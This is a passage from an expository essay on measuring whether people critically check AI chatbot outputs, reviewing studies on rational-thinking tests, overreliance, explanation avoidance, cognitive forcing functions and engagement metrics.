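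If researchers randomly assigned the amount of explanation, *a* would estimate a causal effect, but *b* would still be a correlation, since interest in politics could increase both engagement and learning. To test whether engagement causes learning, researchers would need to change engagement directly, perhaps by asking randomly chosen users to say in their own words why a claim is true. Even then, any improvement might come from the extra time those users spent on the topic.

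### Tests of rational thinking

Conversation analysis depends on the reasoning people type out, but a test of rational thinking doesn't need a conversation. Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak developed the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which includes problems that people often get wrong when they answer quickly. Suppose a train ticket and a sandwich cost £22 together, and the ticket costs £20 more than the sandwich. Many people's first thought is that the sandwich costs £2, but it costs £1. Nothing prompts them to think again, so this kind of problem is more like a silent defect in a program than a failed check.

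A CART score describes a person's general disposition and skills, not what they did in a particular session. Tom might do well on the test and still spend 40 seconds thinking about what to wear. In Bayesian terms, the score could change the prior odds that a user is regulating inquiry, but it would add no evidence from the session. It could also help researchers interpret other measures. For example, if people who read explanations for longer catch more errors only because reflective people do both, the relationship should shrink once researchers adjust for reflectiveness.

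That requires a test that measures reflectiveness well. Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART*, gave a Dutch translation to 185 first-year engineering students. The test has 12 subtests and takes about two hours. Adding up the answers in a subtest makes sense only if the questions measure the same thing. This was true of all the questions in two subtests and some of the questions in three others. In the remaining seven, no set of questions formed a single scale.

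On average, 20% of the answers to each question were missing, and the gaps became more common as the test went on. Students said they found the repetition tedious. Tillema and colleagues had to count many missing answers as wrong, which may have affected their results. A long test of whether people think carefully may also partly measure their willingness to finish it.

### When agreement between measures is evidence

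Woodruff and Hewitt's proposal in *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* is based on triangulation, which means combining measures to make up for their separate weaknesses. Triangulation works only if the measures' errors have different causes.

Suppose again that users regulate their inquiry in 30% of sessions, and that two signs each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 9, and seeing both raises the probability of regulation to 79%. But if one sign appears whenever the other does, it adds nothing, and the probability rises only to 56%.

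Measures taken from the same conversation are likely to share errors. A talkative user who trusts the AI completely may spend a long time in the chat, ask many follow-up questions and use plenty of reasoning words. All three measures would then wrongly suggest critical thinking, because each was raised by the user's talkativeness. Confusion could also raise all three.

Language models that label conversations can share errors too. Do, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Cognitive Engagement in Collaborative Discourse with an Extended ICAP Framework*, had people and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, rate the engagement of students solving puzzles in groups, using a seven-point version of ICAP. Agreement, measured with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.85 to 0.89 between the two models, but only about 0.58 to 0.64 between the models and the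 human coders' agreed ratings. A researcher who used one model to confirm the other's labels would be far too confident in them. The two human coders scored 0.97 with each other, but they had trained together and discussed their disagreements, so they may also have shared some mistakes.

Researchers can look for errors that the measures share in sessions where they have good evidence that the user did not check, such as when the user accepted a seeded error that a simple sum would have exposed. If long reading times and constructive messages still tend to occur together in these sessions, something other than checking is producing both, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would exaggerate the evidence.

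Measures can also disagree, and probably often do, as they did when Fan, Rakovic and colleagues compared logs with thinking aloud. Averaging them doesn't solve this. Irene's low scores for reading time and conversation would outweigh her correct judgment, while a talkative user who missed an error could get a respectable score.

Researchers should choose a rule for resolving such conflicts before they see the data, or they could favour whichever measure gives the result they want. When judging whether a user checked a claim, they could give a correct and specific objection priority over any measure of time. If the measures conflict and nobody knows whether the AI was right, the session should count as undetermined. Zhuang and colleagues also recommend reporting separate indicators, because a single score would hide the differences between them.

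### A workable design

A study combining the most useful measures would start with a baseline for each person on each kind of task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers' thoroughness ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, and the table of ICAP levels shows how much the activity matters. The tasks should also differ in how much checking they need. A user who checks 80% of risky claims and 20% of trivial ones is adjusting their effort to the risk, while one who checks half of each is not, though both may do the same amount of checking overall.

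The researchers would then code each user message for objections, reasons and whether the user typed it or clicked a suggestion. A language model could label all the messages, and people could check a random sample plus extra examples of the rare labels.

Occasionally seeding errors, and comparing how users respond to them and to similar correct outputs, would show whether users challenge the right claims. The results would be more useful for groups than for individuals. If one person catches 5 of 10 errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If 100 people see two errors each and catch half of them, the margin of error for the group is about 7 percentage points, or slightly wider because each person's two results are related.

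Finally, participants would solve new problems without AI before the study and at least several days after it. The delay matters because early gains can fade, as they did in the *Althea* experiment.

This design would take a lot of work. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education*, collected 10,632 exchanges between programming students and an AI assistant and analysed a sample of 2,782 for signs of planning, monitoring and evaluation. Two coders who each spent two minutes per exchange on a sample of that size would need about 185 hours in total, plus time to write the rules and settle disagreements. Language models reduce this work, but people still have to check the labels and design believable errors for each subject.

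It would also intrude on people's privacy more than a click log does. Conversations can reveal someone's health, politics or difficulties at work, and a personal baseline requires linking many of them to one person. Furniturewala and colleagues used an AI service that didn't store messages, and they kept survey answers and chat logs on separate servers, connected only by anonymous identifiers. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, but people who know someone will read their messages may still avoid asking naive questions.

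Seeded errors and tests interrupt the work that researchers want to observe. Users who notice a planted mistake may become suspicious of everything, as one of the programmers did, and users who miss one may act on it unless the system corrects it in time. Seeded errors are therefore unsuitable for real medical questions, for example, even though missed mistakes matter most there. A company could reasonably run the whole design with a few hundred volunteers on practice tasks, then use the results to decide which of its ordinary logs indicate whether users are regulating their inquiry.

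## How incentives and interface design change the traces

A user who never opens an explanation gets the lowest possible score on any indicator based on reading, asking or objecting. Whether that score is fair depends on why they skipped it. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain, and sometimes they would rather not know what the explanation contains. Designers can also change what users do by making an explanation easier to check or requiring a response to it, so the same trace can mean different things in different interfaces.

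### When an explanation is worth checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a strategic choice. Someone who receives AI advice can do the task alone, check the advice or accept it unchecked. Each option has drawbacks, mainly the time and effort it takes, and benefits, such as a reward for being right. People tend to pick the option that seems to offer the best balance, though not always consciously. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task, and if being right matters enough to justify the remaining effort.

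This could explain why explanations often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading the explanation often took about as much effort as the task itself. They tested this with mazes, where they could vary the two kinds of effort separately. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

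In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighting the route had no detectable effect on overreliance in small or medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too, but the overall pattern fits their explanation that people can easily solve a small maze without help, while searching a large one takes much longer than following a line. The paper's model estimate appears to be in log odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer in the largest mazes were nearly six times as high without the route as with it, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 16.

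The explanation had to be easy to use to reduce the number of wrong answers people accepted. When another 170 people received the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw it highlighted, and about as many as people with no explanation. The directions contained the same information, but users had to match each word to the maze. In a small exploratory experiment, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

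Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied the reward. They paid 114 people a bonus for each large maze solved correctly, which was 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. A simple calculation shows how much the incentive changed:

value of a perfect check = chance that the AI is wrong × bonus for being right

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes in this experiment, so a perfect check was worth 12.5 cents per maze with the large bonus and 0.25 cents with the small one. At the experiments' standard payment of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal 37.5 seconds and 0.75 seconds of pay. Nobody can check a maze of 2,500 squares in 0.75 seconds, so people who accepted the AI's answer for a 1-cent bonus may have been matching their effort to the stakes quite well.

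These experiments measured how many wrong answers people accepted, so whether people chose to check is an inference. Someone who never decided to look for mistakes might still notice a line that runs through a wall. A maze route is also unusually easy to verify, because the maze contains everything needed to test it. Reading a chatbot's explanation of why the train is cheaper doesn't establish that the fuel price it uses is right, so checking the explanation may take far more effort than reading it.

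On this account, skipping an explanation can still be a sign of well-regulated inquiry. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) compares ignoring AI explanations to skipping privacy policies, and recommends concentrating on cases where engaging with an explanation is well worth the effort. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed similarly chose not to check low-priority AI work.

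But people respond to the drawbacks and benefits they perceive, and their perceptions may be wrong. If Tom skips an explanation because he believes chatbots never make arithmetic mistakes, his choice is strategic but based on a false belief.

### When people would rather not know

The economist Alex Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found a less innocent reason for skipping explanations. Participants acted as loan officers whose decisions could determine how a private US lender allocated real $10,000 loans. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that 2,512 people took part. They saw pairs of unemployed applicants, with details including each applicant's income, race and gender. The AI system put one applicant's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation and fund only the low-risk applicant,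 or override it and fund both.

Chan randomly varied how people were paid. Some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents and others received $1 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*. Many could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's prediction. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

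In Chan's study, participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with arbitrary details, so a desire to save time doesn't easily explain it. The study's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), gives whether a phone number was odd or even as the arbitrary detail. The effect also faded when participants expected a purely financial explanation. Chan concludes that people were avoiding evidence of discrimination that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. They had some reason to expect discomfort, since participants who learned that race and gender had raised an applicant's predicted risk were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the applicants equally.

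Roughly half of the participants skipped the explanation, but the repayment bonus accounts for only about one in six of the skips logged among people who could earn it. The other people who skipped it may have been avoiding the same discomfort without a financial reason, or may have thought the default risks differed enough to decide without it.

Higher stakes led to more checking in the maze experiment and more avoidance in the loan experiment because the bonuses rewarded different things. Participants in the maze earned a bonus for finding the right exit, and checking the route helped them find it. The loan bonus depended on repayment, and an explanation could give people a moral reason to choose the less profitable option. The cost-benefit account covers both cases if it includes discomfort. It explains why people skip explanations, but it doesn't establish whether they have inquired well.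 Loan participants who avoided the explanation may have served their own interests while remaining ignorant of something relevant to a fair decision.

People can also misjudge what an explanation is worth. In a second experiment, Chan asked people how much they would pay to learn why an AI system had rated a borrower with a two-year employment gap as high risk. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because participants now had a reason to discount the rating if the AI had marked the borrower down for the gap, but not if it had relied on something else. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when Chan led them through the reasoning.

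These reasons can all leave the same trace. Suppose Irene leaves the chatbot's explanation unopened because a mistake would cost her only £2, while Tom leaves it unopened because he wants to drive and suspects the figures favour the train. Both logs record an unopened explanation. Asking them why may not help, because Tom has a reason to hide his motive. When Chan let participants reduce other people's earnings for accepting biased recommendations, they deducted 51% more from those who had chosen not to learn about the bias.

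Researchers can separate effort-saving from avoidance in groups by changing one factor at a time, as Chan did by replacing race and gender with phone numbers. If people open explanations more often when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, the desire to save effort probably explains some of the skipping. If they open explanations more often once the uncomfortable information is removed, avoidance probably explains some of it. Researchers can't tell from either comparison why a particular person closed a particular explanation.

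### Making people stop and think

Some designers try to prevent careless acceptance by adding cognitive forcing functions to the interface. These are steps that interrupt a quick decision to make the person think analytically. Doctors have long used them, including checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI explanations in an experiment that has influenced much of the later work.

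The data came from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI system suggested both, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar its flavour was. It identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

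Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds while the software claimed to be processing the picture. The results for choosing the ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with a forcing step |
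|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all questions barely changed, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. The averages imply that when the AI's choice of ingredient was right, people rejected it about 28% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 33% of the time with a forcing step. Discrimination between wrong and right advice would then have risen from about 0.08 to 0.19. These are rough estimates from adjusted averages, but they suggest that the steps made people somewhat more discerning as well as more sceptical.

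People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they trusted and liked the system less. A designer who relied on user ratings might therefore have removed the steps that were helping. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more when a correct answer required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, these people's accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while the change for the others was not statistically significant. But both groups became much better at finding the ingredient, so the evidence of unequal benefits depends on which part of the task is counted.

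### Forcing steps for AI-written plans

Many current AI systems propose a plan before carrying out a task, so users can check the plan as well as the finished work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared steps that force users to examine these plans in an experiment with 214 people. Participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a meeting. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans, and each error carried through to the draft.

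One group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it, either from a list or in their own words. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback for the AI, and the researchers used this feedback to determine whether each participant had noticed the error.

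People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and those who considered failures missed the most, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, which had no forcing step, in direct comparisons, so these results don't show that either exercise was better than none. In the paper's regression, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. That model also reverses the paper's finding about which tasks were harder, so its outcome may have been coded backwards. If so, the assumptions group would have had higher odds of accurate feedback than the control group.

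Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful for giving feedback, but it did not make their feedback significantly more accurate than the control group's. How hard people felt they had thought again did not reliably indicate whether they had found more mistakes.

Ghosh and colleagues also looked for signs of engagement in the logs. People in the assumptions group had to complete a prompt for only one step of the plan, but on average they attempted several. The researchers interpret this as active engagement rather than an attempt to get past an obstacle. The extra prompts are better evidence than the required one, because a click that every user must make appears in all regulated and all unregulated sessions and so has a likelihood ratio of 1.

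People can click voluntarily for reasons other than checking. The researchers had offered a bonus for high-quality feedback, and some people may have opened more prompts because they were confused or wondered whether they had to. Comparing how many extra prompts each person opened with the errors they found would be a better test of whether the prompts reflected checking.

What even an optional click indicates depends on what the interface offers. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, the same button revealed both the suggestion and the explanation, so a user who clicked wanted help but may have wanted only the suggestion. A separate button for the explanation would give clearer evidence of interest in the AI's reasons, but it would also make it easy for people like Chan's loan officers to avoid them.

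### When an indicator becomes a target

Indicators used to reward people or choose designs are also subject to Goodhart's law, often summarised as the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a teacher gives marks for asking a chatbot questions, students will ask more questions whether or not they have any doubts. A company that keeps whichever interface produces the most activity can cause the same problem, even if its users don't know about the target.

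Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, provide a formal measure that makes the problem easy to see. They propose judging explanations by the purpose they serve, and one of their five purposes is "system engagement", intended mainly for systems that recommend entertainment or educational content. In slightly simplified notation, an explanation ξ scores:

M(ξ) = E[Engagement(H, AI | ξ)]

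H is the person, AI is the system, and E means the average over the people and systems of interest. Engagement could be the time people spend interacting or the depth of their interaction. One explanation ranks at least as high as another if its average score is at least as high:

ξ₁ ranks at least as high as ξ₂ if M(ξ₁) ≥ M(ξ₂)

Scoring explanations by how long people spend on them and how many actions they take would reward padding if the score were used to measure thinking, though it may suit a company that wants people to spend more time with its film recommendations. Suppose a designer doubles the length of an explanation that takes 15 seconds to read, without adding any information. If people read all of it, the average time rises to 30 seconds and the longer version ranks higher. A compulsory 30-second wait would also raise the average time, and a compulsory prompt would add at least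 one action. Each change would improve the score even if nobody thought any harder, just as suggested questions can increase the number of follow-ups.

Kenny and colleagues give how often people follow a film recommender's suggestions as an example of system engagement. Applied to a chatbot that gives advice, this measure would count accepting a wrong answer as engagement. Kenny and colleagues don't propose using it that way, and they define separate measures for learning and for how well a person and an AI system perform together. The risk is that someone uses an engagement score where one of those measures is needed.

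An indicator that works well within one interface can be misleading when used to compare interfaces. Suppose that users of a chatbot who spend longer on its explanations usually catch more errors, because careful people read more slowly. If the company tests ten new explanation formats and keeps the one people spend longest on, it will probably pick one that is long, confusingly worded or slow to load. The extra time then comes from the format rather than from more careful reading, so the earlier correlation gives no reason to expect users to catch more errors.

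Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found some evidence that a design can increase engagement without improving accuracy. They tested six forms of support for diabetes meal planning on 108 people, 18 per group. Asking users for their own input significantly increased the researchers' measure of engagement but did not significantly improve accuracy, while showing confidence levels improved both. A designer who looked only at engagement would have counted both designs as successes, although the groups were too small to rule out an effect of user input on accuracy.

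Subtracting the required activity from each score would help a little. If everyone must wait 30 seconds, a researcher can count only the time after the wait, and if everyone must answer one prompt, the researcher can start counting from the second prompt. But some people will use the wait to work out their own answer and then need less time afterwards, so subtracting it would remove some of their thinking. Others may feel that completing the required prompt was enough and skip checks they would otherwise have made.

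### Thought that the interface prompted

Engagement can be real even when an interface prompts it, just as a student who works through an assigned problem has still thought about it. One person Ghosh and colleagues interviewed had skimmed an AI draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. A prompt to identify assumptions led this person back to the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that was not in the source. The log would record a compulsory response, even though the person had found a specific problem.

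To find out how much of the extra activity reflects thought, researchers need an independent measure. They could randomly assign people to the old or new design, plant the same errors in both, and compare how well each group distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones. This would also separate engagement from its results, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

In an invented example, users of the old design spend an average of 20 seconds on an explanation and catch 30% of the planted errors. Among these users, every ten seconds above the average is associated with a catch rate 10 percentage points higher. A new design raises the average time to 50 seconds. If the relationship between time and error detection stayed the same, users should now catch about 60% of the errors. If they still catch 30%, the new design has probably added activity without adding engagement. If they catch 40%, and reject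 no more correct outputs than before, some of the extra engagement is real, but the time spent greatly overstates it.

The three forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested probably induced some real thinking, since people caught more of the AI's mistakes and seem to have become better at telling its good advice from its bad. The designs did not differ significantly in performance, but their logs would look very different. One would contain a long wait, another an extra click and the third an initial answer. Differences between the raw traces would therefore reflect the designs more than how well people had checked.

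The measure also has to match the purpose. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance with several steps, including making people answer first, but when Gajos and Mamykina required this in their meal experiments, people learned no more than they did from minimal feedback. A school that adopted such a step to help students learn might therefore be disappointed, even if a company could truthfully report that it made users think more about the immediate decision.

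With a forcing step, the software decides when users must stop and think, so catching more errors doesn't show that they are regulating their own inquiry. The software also imposes the same step on trivial and risky claims. To see what users decide for themselves, researchers could remove the step from randomly chosen tasks once people are used to it, and vary how serious a mistake would be. Users who have learned to regulate their inquiry should keep checking risky claims and skip trivial ones.
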